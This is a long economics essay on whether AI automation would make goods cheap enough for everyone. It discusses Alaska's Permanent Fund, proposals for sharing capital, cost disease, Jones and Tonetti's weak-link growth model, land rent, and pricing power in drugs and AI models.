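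The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, warns against assuming that other countries could copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had an effective bureaucracy with little corruption. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies beforehand did not. This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would enter an age of automation with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

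Even so, Norway is a weak test of what happens when a government stops needing workers. About 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on workers' wages and spending. Congo gets about the same share of its revenue from mining as Norway gets from oil, and most of its people are extremely poor. But Congo also has a far smaller budget per person and a long history of war, so its poverty can't be blamed on mining revenue alone.

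That problem affects research on the resource curse in general. A country with few other industries will depend heavily on its mines even if mining did not hold the others back. Poverty and weak government can therefore cause dependence on resources as well as result from it, and the two effects are hard to separate by comparing countries.

Alaska is a closer test because it has had no state income tax since 1980. Its constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026 and supplied $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

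Alaska has paid an annual dividend since 1982, and almost everyone who lives there for a full year can claim it. The legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs, and nearly 600,000 people were due to receive both, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million in total.

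Alaska's dividends come out of the same money as much of the state's budget. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) put the withdrawal for the 2027 financial year at $4 billion, to cover both government spending and the dividend. Divided equally among the dividend's recipients, that would be about $6,700 each. About 15 percent of the withdrawal reaches them as dividends, and the rest pays for public services, which they also use.

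In June 2026 former Alaska governor Bill Walker, who was running for the office again, proposed paying each recipient $10,000 and then ending the Permanent Fund dividend for good, which would help close the state's deficit, according to *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). The $10,000 equals ten years of dividends at the 2026 rate, while an equal share of the whole fund would be about $153,000 per recipient. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley (2026) opposes cutting the dividend to pay for government because this takes proportionally more from middle- and lower-income families.

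Alaska's experience gives some support to both sides. A democracy has sent money to nearly all its residents for more than four decades without requiring them to work. But nobody could live on $1,000 a year, and the amount depends on each year's budget even though the recipients can vote. Alaskans also have wages and can turn to federal programmes, so the state has never had to provide most of their income.

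### Support for people who do not work

Drago and Laine's argument seems to imply that governments would already neglect people whose labour has little value. Trammell and Ho (2026) reply in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to poor, disabled and especially elderly people. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI and robotics that could take over most human work.

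Rich people might go on paying taxes even if they didn't need the work of the people those taxes support. If one rich person cheats on their taxes today, the others' taxes fund the courts and officials who make that person pay. Each of the others keeps paying partly because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. This arrangement lasts as long as most taxpayers expect the rest to go on supporting it.

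According to the introduction to Bruenig (2026), *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, most Americans do not have a job at any given time, counting children, retired people and full-time carers. People in the United States move from a job into joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig thinks governments already know how to support people without jobs, through unemployment benefits, child allowances, public health care and education, and could use the same tools if AI displaced many more workers.

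This shows that large and lasting transfers are possible, but the elderly are a favourable example. Most of them worked and paid taxes, so other people feel they have earned their pensions. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. The elderly also vote in large numbers. None of this depends on their current labour, which supports Trammell and Ho's case, but much of it would not apply to a young adult who had never had a job and never would. People with lifelong disabilities are a better comparison, and rich countries' support for them suggests that compassion has some influence.

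The larger difference is who pays. Today's transfers come mostly from a broad working population, which still has all the leverage that Drago and Laine describe. Under full automation, a small number of owners might have to support nearly everyone else. The recipients would hold an overwhelming majority of votes, but they could no longer back those votes with a strike.

Voters may also be slow to ask for transfers. In Blue Rose Research polling reported by Bruenig, 54 percent of Americans wanted to address AI-caused unemployment by creating good jobs, and only 17 percent favoured direct income support. Those answers might change quickly once good jobs became impossible to create, but voters would have less leverage by then.

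### Who controls the machines

Trammell and Ho concede that people might want something more secure than an arrangement among taxpayers. They order the main proposals by how much control each would give ordinary people over the capital that produced most of the income.

| Remedy | What it adds | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts, with no policy at all | Owners stop giving |
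| UBI | A legal right to a payment, and votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms | Politicians cut it, or firms move out of reach |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends and shareholder votes for the state, wherever the firms go | The government spends the money on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends and votes that go directly to each citizen | The state or large owners stop respecting small shareholders' rights |
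| Universal basic capital with shut-off switches | Physical power to stop the machines | Sabotage, accidents, or owners who find a way round the switch |

Under the weakest arrangement, owners might give because each wants to keep the others' cooperation, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this "philanthropic equilibrium". A universal basic income (UBI) replaces the gift with a legal right. Recipients could vote against a government that cut it, and the government could tax and regulate firms that did business in the country, though it could do much less about a firm that left.

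A public wealth fund would deal with that problem by owning part of the firm. If a robot maker moved from California to Singapore, the American government might lose tax revenue, but an American fund with 10 percent of the shares would still receive 10 percent of the dividends. The fund could also vote on how managers ran the company. OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders have both proposed national funds, as Fortune and the LPE Project reported.

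Khosla wrote in a Financial Times article, which Kritik Bakis reprinted as *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), that a fund with stakes in AI companies would make every American "a capital owner". Judging by Alaska's state fund, that may be only partly true. Residents collectively own the fund, which is worth about $153,000 for each dividend recipient, but no resident can claim that share, and legislators decide how much of the earnings residents get.

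Universal basic capital would give every citizen assets that earn an income, and that income would reach them without going through the legislature. Citizens would hold the shares personally, receive the dividends and vote at shareholder meetings. If each recipient in Alaska owned $153,000 of shares and drew income at the same rate as the state does, they would get about $6,700 a year. The state would then have to raise taxes or cut services to make up for the lost income. People might also sell their shares and end up with nothing, so Trammell and Ho suggest that governments could restrict sales.

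Personal ownership would still depend on courts to enforce it. To show what more control would look like, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens physical equipment with a switch that lets them redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. If owners or the state stopped paying them, citizens could stop the machines, much as workers now stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. But it is the only one of the five proposals that would directly restore the leverage people would lose with their jobs.

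The order has exceptions. Millions of small shareholders might struggle to act together, so a democratic government that voted a large block of shares could give citizens more influence over a company than they would have separately. Cash also leaves people freer, because anyone who wanted shares could buy them with their UBI. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway. People might save too little because they trust the next payment to arrive. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few owners with armies of drones, a benefit that no single buyer would pay for. And a government could probably manage investments, or install switches, more cheaply than millions of people acting alone.

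Timing matters for all of these plans except philanthropy. A government has to pass a law to create a UBI, and it has to acquire assets to create a fund or give people capital. Owners may resist both. If Drago and Laine are right, people can demand these policies most effectively while the economy still needs their work, before many of them feel any need for a transfer.

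## What would stay expensive

Cheap production helps households only if it lowers the prices of the things they buy. In the United States, prices have fallen most in recent decades for things that take up little of the household budget. Televisions have become 98 percent cheaper since 1997, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*, while college tuition has more than tripled.

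The price changes below compare the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for October 2026 with its *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* for December 2000. Overall prices rose 94 percent over that period. The tuition figure comes from Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026), which uses the same official data up to September 2025. *Charted* also shows child care up 185 percent and hospital services up 275 percent.

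| Part of the budget | Share of average household's spending, 2024 | Share for poorest fifth, 2024 | Price changes since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, utilities and furnishings | 33% | 42% | Rent +141%, gas and electricity +120% |
| Transport | 17% | 15% | New vehicles +25%, vehicle repair +162% |
| Food | 13% | 16% | Groceries +90%, restaurant meals +135% |
| Health care | 8% | 10% | Medical services +143% |
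| Clothing | 3% | 3% | +8% |
| Education | 2% | 2% | College tuition +196% |

The shares for the poorest fifth are estimates. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, who work on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' spending surveys, report that this group's housing costs rose by $620, or 4.4 percent, in 2024. That implies housing costs of about $14,700, out of total spending that the bureau put at $35,046. Free clothes would save these households 3 percent of their budget, while housing and health care take more than half.

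The fall in television prices also overstates what a poor household saves. Official statisticians count a larger, sharper screen as a price cut even if the shop price stays the same, so the cheapest set on sale has not become 98 percent cheaper.

The record looks better when wages are included. Human Progress' *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry’s “Chart of the Century”* calculated that prices rose 92.6 percent between January 2000 and December 2025 while average hourly wages rose 131.1 percent, so an hour's work bought about a fifth more. Only five of the 14 items it tracked rose faster than wages: medical care, hospital services, child care, college tuition and textbooks. Housing did not, although tenants' rents alone rose roughly as fast as wages. This is good news for people with jobs, but somebody whose money income stayed the same could buy only about half as much as in 2000.

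### Cost disease

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen found one reason for this pattern in the 1960s while studying the performing arts. Vincent explains in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* that a Beethoven string quartet takes the same four musicians and the same time to play as it did in 1800, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave for other jobs. Economists call the resulting rise in the relative cost of such services "cost disease."

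Imagine a factory worker and a carer who both earn $20 an hour. The factory worker makes ten lamps an hour, so each lamp takes $2 of labour, and an hour of care costs as much as ten lamps. New machines then let the factory worker make 100 lamps an hour, and competition for workers pushes wages up to $40 an hour. A lamp now takes 40 cents of labour. The carer looks after people as before, but the care home has to pay $40 an hour to keep her. An hour of care has doubled in price and now costs as much as 100 lamps.

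The factory worker is better off, because an hour's pay still buys an hour of care and now buys ten times as many lamps. Cost disease hurts people whose incomes don't rise with wages.

The household in the earlier example spends $6,000 of its $30,000 budget on land rent. Suppose it spends another $6,000 on care, teaching and repairs that only people can do. If everything except rent and these services becomes 90 percent cheaper, the same basket costs $13,800, compared with $8,400 if machines could do that work too. If wages also double, it costs $19,800.

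Human Progress blames governments instead. Its article *Time Pricing Mark Perry's Latest Chart of the Century* points out that the five items whose prices rose faster than wages are also the ones that governments subsidize and regulate most. *Service costs aren't exploding anymore*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, describes a similar view among libertarians, who blamed policies that restricted supply while subsidizing demand. As its title suggests, the post also says the rise in service costs has eased.

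Vehicle repair is a useful check on this, because governments subsidize it far less than medicine and it still takes a lot of people's time. Its price rose 162 percent, more than the price of medical services. Restaurant meals, which take more labour than groceries, also rose faster in price than groceries. Both facts fit cost disease better than government interference, although cars have also become more complicated to fix. Textbook prices fit government interference better, because printing another copy takes hardly any labour. In Europe, Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor found some of the price pattern Baumol predicted, but concluded that it had not been substantial so far.

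If a service is expensive because it takes many hours of people's time, a machine that could do the work would make it cheap. The machine would help much less where prices are high because a government limits how many hospitals or nurseries can open, until the government changed the rules.

Cost disease also depends on wages rising. If AI replaced millions of office workers and many of them looked for jobs in care, carers' pay could fall. That would make care cheaper for pensioners who need it, but it wouldn't help the carers.

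### Why infinite software might add 2 percent

The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that the slowest-improving parts of a process, which he calls weak links, hold back the rest. A personal computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, he says in aLine quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Similarly, the failure of a single seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, no matter how well its other parts worked.

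*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this idea into a model of the whole economy. Producing anything takes many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, just as a restaurant with unlimited recipes still needs somebody to cook.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy, total output is multiplied by

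[1 ÷ (1 − *s*)] raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ).

The table applies this formula to three cases.

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

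Infinite software would therefore make the economy about 2 percent larger if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and at that value they calculate that automating all the cognitive work people could do remotely at a computer would add only about 18 percent. Even infinite productivity in 95 percent of tasks would make the economy less than four times as large. The argument that supporting everyone would take a tiny share of output depends on about five doublings, and this is less than two.

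With 95 percent of tasks automated, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain in total output from 3.6 times to 8,000 times. Jones and Tonetti chose their value of σ using evidence about how firms combine tasks now, but people might find ways around a weak link once everything else was free. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnostic skill could catch more diseases early and need fewer hours of nursing. The formula also measures only total output, which hides large differences between goods. With cognitive work automated, a household could get legal or medical advice for almost nothing and still pay for a nurse and a plumber.

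Jones and Tonetti also simulated how growth might change as machines took over more tasks, including research. If automation continues at its past pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. At 2.5 percent growth, incomes would take about 140 years to double five times. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In that case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

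The slower forecast relies on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over each year since 1950, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

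Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how long they expect the weak links to last. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, found much of the talk sensible but expects machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner, bringing growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). Jones agrees in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth depends on automating these tasks, but writes that the need to automate the vast majority of them delays the benefits.

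### Energy, permits and slow adoption

Replacing workers with AI would not remove the cost of energy. Utilities and motor fuel made up about 9 percent of the average American household's spending in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and making nearly everything else also takes energy. Gasoline prices rose 37 percent in the year to October 2026, far too quickly for oil workers' pay to explain the increase. Robots could eventually build enough solar panels and batteries to make power very cheap. Until then, they would add to the demand for power, and the data centres that run AI already compete with households for it.

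Materials could stay costly too. Even if robots did the mining, companies would have to dig deeper or process poorer ore as they used up the best deposits.

For housing, building permits could matter more than either. A home might sell for $500,000, of which $300,000 pays for construction and $200,000 for a plot with permission to build. If robots cut the construction cost to $30,000 but the city grants no more permits than before, the same buyers compete for the same number of homes and still pay about $500,000. The owner of the plot can then sell it for about $470,000. If the city let builders put up as many homes as they liked, competition between them would lower the price, and taller buildings would spread the cost of each plot over more households.

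Hospitals, courts and other organisations may also be slow to use machines that already work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. Even if AI designed a new medicine in a day, patients would still wait years for clinical trials. Some places ban AI legal advice, and people resist self-driving cars even though, according to the paper, they are safer than human drivers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption trails invention by decades where mistakes can kill people.

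Kapoor and his colleagues don't think these delays are permanent. They ask whether regulators could test drugs faster, for instance by simulating some trials on computers. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels found that American industries that use AI more already tend to charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is only a correlation, and AI may have spread fastest where costs were falling anyway.

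Even temporary delays could do a lot of harm if people lose income before prices fall. Companies can adopt AI for office work without building anything, while cheaper homes and medical care need construction, permits and trials, so a family could lose its salary ten years before its rent falls.

### Robot nurses and robot builders

Under full automation, the goods and services described so far that would stay expensive because they take people's time would become cheap. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to need people for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. But they give no reason why machines could never do this work, and an optimist can reply that once a robot can rewire one old building, robots could soon rewire all of them.

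If machines eventually master every task, the limits in the table above disappear. Output then grows as fast as people can build more and better machines, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes. Automating the last 5 percent of tasks would therefore matter more than automating the first 95 percent. It may be hard to tell in advance from growth figures whether this will happen. In the simulation based on past automation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or 3 percent of tasks always need people.

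Some people would still want a human teacher or nurse, and human time would remain limited. That wouldn't prevent material abundance if robots could do these jobs well. A patient who could get excellent care from a robot for almost nothing, but had to pay extra for a human nurse, would still have ample health care. Companionship is harder to replace, because for many people it matters that another person has chosen to be there.

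Cities would also still have building rules under full automation. Robots could build towers quickly and cheaply, but homeowners might still vote against having one next door.

### Farmland, city plots and the best address

Land rent is an example of scarcity rent, the income from owning something whose supply cannot increase. The English economist David Ricardo explained in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) how this income arises on farms.

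Three fields take the same work to farm and yield 100, 80 and 60 sacks of grain. If people need 240 sacks, farmers have to use all three. The worst field only just repays the work, so nobody will pay rent for it. A farmer would pay up to 20 sacks to rent the middle field and up to 40 to rent the best one, because that is how much more they yield than the worst field. Total rent is 60 sacks. Rent is high because people need the poorer land, and it does not cause grain to be expensive.

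If better machines double every yield, the best field produces 200 sacks, the middle one needs to supply only 40 of its possible 160, and the worst goes unused. Only the best field still earns rent, which is now 40 sacks, and each sack is worth less than before. So a fixed supply isn't enough to keep land expensive. Farmland could become much cheaper if AI raised yields faster than demand for food grew.

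Song reaches a similar result for computing power. If people want a fixed amount of output and each chip keeps doing more work, the income from owning chips shrinks to nearly nothing, even if nobody makes more chips. Chip owners keep earning rent if chips strictly limit output to less than people want.

City land would stay expensive because people want to be in particular places, and only so many can live five minutes from the same beach. Faster transport eases the shortage by bringing more places within reach, as railways and cars did, and self-driving cars could make a long commute less tiring.

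The economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that are valuable because others have less of them, like the best address in a city or a degree that few people have. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. If 100 families want the ten houses on a lake and everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of the houses will rise about tenfold, and the same ten families will probably live there.

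Positional goods, such as a house on the lake, don't prevent material abundance if families can live well without them. They become an obstacle when people need them to get a necessity. If the only good school admits only children who live nearby, parents have to compete for expensive houses to get an education that might otherwise cost very little.

### How cheap goods could raise rents

Cheaper goods could even make land more expensive, because people who spend less on food and clothes have more left to bid for homes. Song uses a purely theoretical model to work out when this would happen.

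The model has automated goods, land and other goods. Machines make the automated goods, and people buy a quantity *X* of them at price *q* each. Land is fixed at *S* plots, which rent for *p* each. The economy also has a quantity *M* of other resources, which people can consume directly as "other goods" or use to make automated goods. Making the automated goods takes *qX* of these resources, which leaves *M* − *qX* to consume directly.

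Song assumes that people get less and less extra satisfaction from each additional unit of land and of other goods. For a person with *s* plots, one more plot adds β/*s*, where β measures the taste for land. One more unit of other goods adds γ/*z*, where *z* is how much the person already has and γ measures the taste for those goods. A unit of other goods costs $1 and a plot costs *p*, so a dollar spent on land adds β/(*ps*). A sensible buyer shifts money between the two until the last dollar does equally well on either:

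β/(*ps*) = γ/*z*, which means *ps* = (β/γ) × *z*.

Each person's spending on land is therefore β/γ times their spending on other goods. The same is true of the whole economy if everyone has the same β and γ. All the land together earns *pS*, and people consume *M* − *qX* of other goods, so

total scarcity rent = *pS* = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*).

Rent does not reduce *M*, since it only moves purchasing power from tenants to landowners.

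Take *M* = 100 and β = γ, so people spend as much on land as on other goods. At first, automated goods cost $1 each and people buy 60 of them. The price then falls to 10 cents.

| Automated goods people buy | Price | Spending on them (*qX*) | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1.00 | $60 | $40 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $10 | $90 |
| 600 | $0.10 | $60 | $40 |
| 800 | $0.10 | $80 | $20 |

Whether rent rises or falls depends on how quickly people tire of additional automated goods. If they soon have enough, they buy only 100, so spending on these goods falls to $10 and the money saved pushes rent up to $90. If they want ten times as much as before, spending stays at $60 and rent at $40. If they want even more, making automated goods uses more resources than before, and rent falls.

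Elon Musk expects people to run out of things to want, but in Song's model that is the case in which rents rise most. If the land rent of the household in the earlier example rose in the same proportion as rent in the model, from 40 to 90, it would go from $6,000 to $13,500. After a 90 percent fall in the price of everything else, the whole basket would cost $15,900, still only about half of what it costs today. The model also limits how far rents can rise. Even if automated goods became free, total rent in the model's example could not exceed $100.

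Song's model assumes the supply of the fixed good can't change, but high rents would encourage developers to build upwards and people to move to cheaper towns. Song also holds *M* constant, but if AI made other resources more plentiful as well, people could bid more for land and rents could go higher.

American spending since 2000 fits Song's idea but doesn't test it. Goods other than food and energy fell from 23.4 percent of the official basket at the end of 1999 to 18.8 percent in September 2026. Over the same period, shelter's share rose from 30.2 to 35.2 percent. But the share of medical services also rose, from 4.5 to 6.8 percent, and their supply isn't fixed. Shelter includes the cost of buildings as well as land, and cities' limits on construction could have raised its price regardless of clothing prices.

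Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012 in *No Price Like Home* (2017). After inflation, prices stayed about the same until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose strongly. Rising land prices accounted for about 80 percent of the increase after the Second World War. Matthew Rognlie (2015) found that housing accounted for the entire long-term increase since 1948 in the share of rich countries' income going to owners of capital.

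In the decades before 1950, incomes grew a great deal and houses did not become more expensive in real terms. That is encouraging, but the decades since show that it can change. Neither period had anything like full automation, which would remove one of the main reasons people pay high rents. Many people live in expensive cities because their jobs are there. Without those jobs, they could move to places where land costs very little, especially if robots could run a good hospital and school there.

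## Whether lower costs would reach buyers as lower prices

When production costs fall, a firm can pass the saving on to customers or keep it as profit. In the earlier example, a 90 percent fall in the price of reproducible goods brought the household's $30,000 basket down to $8,400. If production costs fell by 90 percent but sellers passed on only half of the saving, the basket would cost $19,200. The pensioner with $10,000 a year could afford the basket only if sellers passed on at least 93 percent of the saving.

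### Recovering a billion dollars

Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a product, and each copy then costs $1 to make. If it charges $1, it loses the whole billion however many copies it sells. To break even, it has to charge

$1 + $1 billion ÷ number of buyers.

| Number of buyers | Break-even price if a copy costs $1 to make | If a copy costs 1 cent to make |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $101 | $100.01 |
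| 1 billion | $2 | $1.01 |

If a product costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per unit to make, and 10 million people each buy one, the price has to be $101 to cover both costs. Cutting the marginal cost by 99 percent would lower that price by 99 cents, while having a hundred times as many buyers would lower it by $99. So a marginal cost near zero leads to a price near zero only if a great many people want the product, the fixed cost is small, or somebody else pays the fixed cost. A drug that cost $1 billion to develop for 10,000 patients with a rare disease would have to sell for about $100,000 per patient to recover that cost, even if the pills cost nothing to make.

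Optimists can reasonably reply that AI could cut fixed costs too. If AI did most of the research and cut the cost of developing the product to $10 million, the company could sell it to 10 million buyers at $2 each.

A company must charge at least its break-even price to survive, but a company without rivals would charge whatever price earned it the most. It would usually still pass on part of a saving. Suppose nobody would buy its product at $100, and each dollar off the price brings in one more customer. Profit is then highest at a price halfway between $100 and the marginal cost. With a marginal cost of $60, the company charges $80 and has 20 customers. If the marginal cost falls to $6, it charges $53 and has 47 customers. Its marginal cost has fallen by 90 percent and its price by 34 percent, while its profit before fixed costs has risen from $400 to $2,209. Competitors with the same technology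 would push the price towards $6.

### What keeps competitors away

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making a product, usually until 20 years after the application. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying books, films and software, and lasts much longer. Governments grant both so that people can recover the cost of creating something that others could copy cheaply.

A company can also control something its rivals need, such as the only good deposit of a mineral. Network effects can keep rivals out too. People join the messaging app their friends already use, so a better app may fail even if it's free.

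High fixed costs by themselves limit competition. If all the customers in a market would together pay $3 billion more than the marginal cost of serving them, and each company has to spend $1 billion to enter, the market can support three companies at most. Those three may compete fiercely, but each may also decide not to cut its price because it expects the other two to match any cut.

### The thousand-dollar pill

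Hepatitis C is a virus that can destroy the liver. In December 2013, American regulators approved sofosbuvir, a highly effective treatment sold by Gilead Sciences. A 12-week course of 84 pills sold for $84,000 in the United States, or $1,000 a pill. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* reports that the course cost $68 to $136 to make, or roughly a dollar a pill.

Gilead had acquired the drug in 2011 by buying Pharmasset, the company developing it, for $11 billion when the final trials were nearly complete. Sales reached $10.3 billion in 2014 and more than $20 billion by 2017, according to *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe*.

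Gilead presumably paid $11 billion because it expected to charge high prices, so the purchase can't explain why the prices had to be high. The $11 billion was not the cost of the research, and nobody outside the company knows what Gilead itself spent on developing the drug. Even if the $11 billion is counted as the fixed cost, about 131,000 American patients paying the launch price would have covered it. Spread over the roughly 160 million people worldwide who needed treatment, it would have been about $70 each, though no company could have expected to reach them all.

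The price of Gilead's hepatitis C drug fell sharply where other companies could make it or a government could bargain over it. Indian manufacturers produced a generic version for $567 a course. In September 2014, Gilead licensed 11 Indian companies to sell generics in 91 low- and middle-income countries. The licence excluded countries where a total of 73 million people had the virus, including Brazil, Thailand and Morocco.

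*Hepatitis C Elimination in Egypt* describes how Egypt's government negotiated directly with Gilead and got a four-week bottle of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir for $300 instead of the American price of $28,000. The government used the drug in what became the largest treatment programme in the world. In 2016, it encouraged Egyptian companies to make generics, and the price of 12 weeks of sofosbuvir with a second drug, daclatasvir, fell from $900 to less than $300.

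In *Minimum prices of generic hepatitis C direct acting antivirals fall below US$50*, Hill, Hughes and colleagues (2018) estimated how low the drugs' prices could go. They started with what Indian exporters charged for the active ingredients, added a cent per tablet and 35 cents a month for packaging, and allowed a 26 percent profit margin. This gave a price of less than $50 per person cured, 99.9 percent below the launch price. Cheaper production explains less than $140 of the difference.

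American prices have fallen much less. *Hepatitis C*, a 2025 review for family doctors, gives list prices of $24,000 for a generic that combines sofosbuvir with another drug and $39,600 for a competing brand. Insurers often negotiate discounts, but even a large one would leave the price far above $50.

Defenders of patents can fairly reply that investors might not have paid for the drug's development without the prospect of large profits. A company also has to earn enough on its successful drugs to cover the ones that fail. These points justify some reward above the cost of making the pills, but they do not show that the reward had to be as large as Gilead's.

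Low prices for new hepatitis C drugs didn't get treatment to everyone with the virus. Hill and colleagues reported that the drugs cured 1.6 million people in 2016, while 1.5 million were newly infected. Patients needed a diagnosis, and someone had to pay for even the cheap pills.

### How fast AI has become cheaper

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that AI developers spend heavily before the first sale but little on each query, so their average cost per user falls as more people use the system. Drugs have a similar cost structure.

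The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of reaching fixed scores on six standard tests fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

The price per token can be a misleading measure of cost, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves but a model uses ten times as many tokens, the same job costs five times as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which puts Altman's tenfold figure at the top of the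 range.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that improved algorithms lowered prices about threefold a year and that better hardware lowered them further. Shrinking profit margins seem to have mattered less than the algorithms. The threefold figure is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 1.5 to 6.8 for it on one test. Still, the estimate suggests that AI companies' costs fell and that buyers got much of the benefit.

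Over the same period, the price of using the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. For material abundance, the price of a given level of ability matters more. If last year's model can explain a medical test well enough, a patient loses little when the newest one costs more. But a worker competing with people who use the newest model may have to pay for it.

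### Open models and the price war

Competition is strongest among sellers of open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run a model and sell access to it. If one seller charges much more than the computing costs, another can offer the same model for less. By November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and middle prices on the science test that Gundlach and colleagues examined, while closed models still got most of the highest scores.

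An open model can also limit what the owner of a closed one charges, since customers who don't need the best model can switch to the open one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI will resemble the electricity grid, with several providers, prices close to cost, and most of the value going to users.

That prediction depends on someone continuing to pay for training. A company that gives its weights away has to recover the fixed cost elsewhere, perhaps by renting out computers, unless a government covers it. If the developers of the best open models stopped publishing new ones, the existing models would stay cheap but gradually fall behind. Publishing weights also doesn't remove every obstacle to switching. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Qwen, the open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.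 A business that has built on one of those adaptations would have to do some work before switching to another model.

The leading closed models have become cheaper too. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That was 20 percent less than OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At those prices, a job that reads 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and writes 10,000 costs $1.20.

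Identical prices can be a sign that a few companies are avoiding competition, but here the second company matched a price cut, which looks more like a price war. But having several sellers does little for buyers if one company owns the product. Amazon and Microsoft also sell GPT-6.2 Astra, and their basic price is the same as OpenAI's.

### Who has gained from AI so far

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing. The figures come from accounts the company published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. If all that computing had served customers, charging them only what the computing cost would have cut Anthropic's prices by about half. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that better algorithms and hardware alone halve the cost of a given AI ability in about six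 months. While AI improves this quickly, buyers gain far more from falling costs than they lose to the markup.

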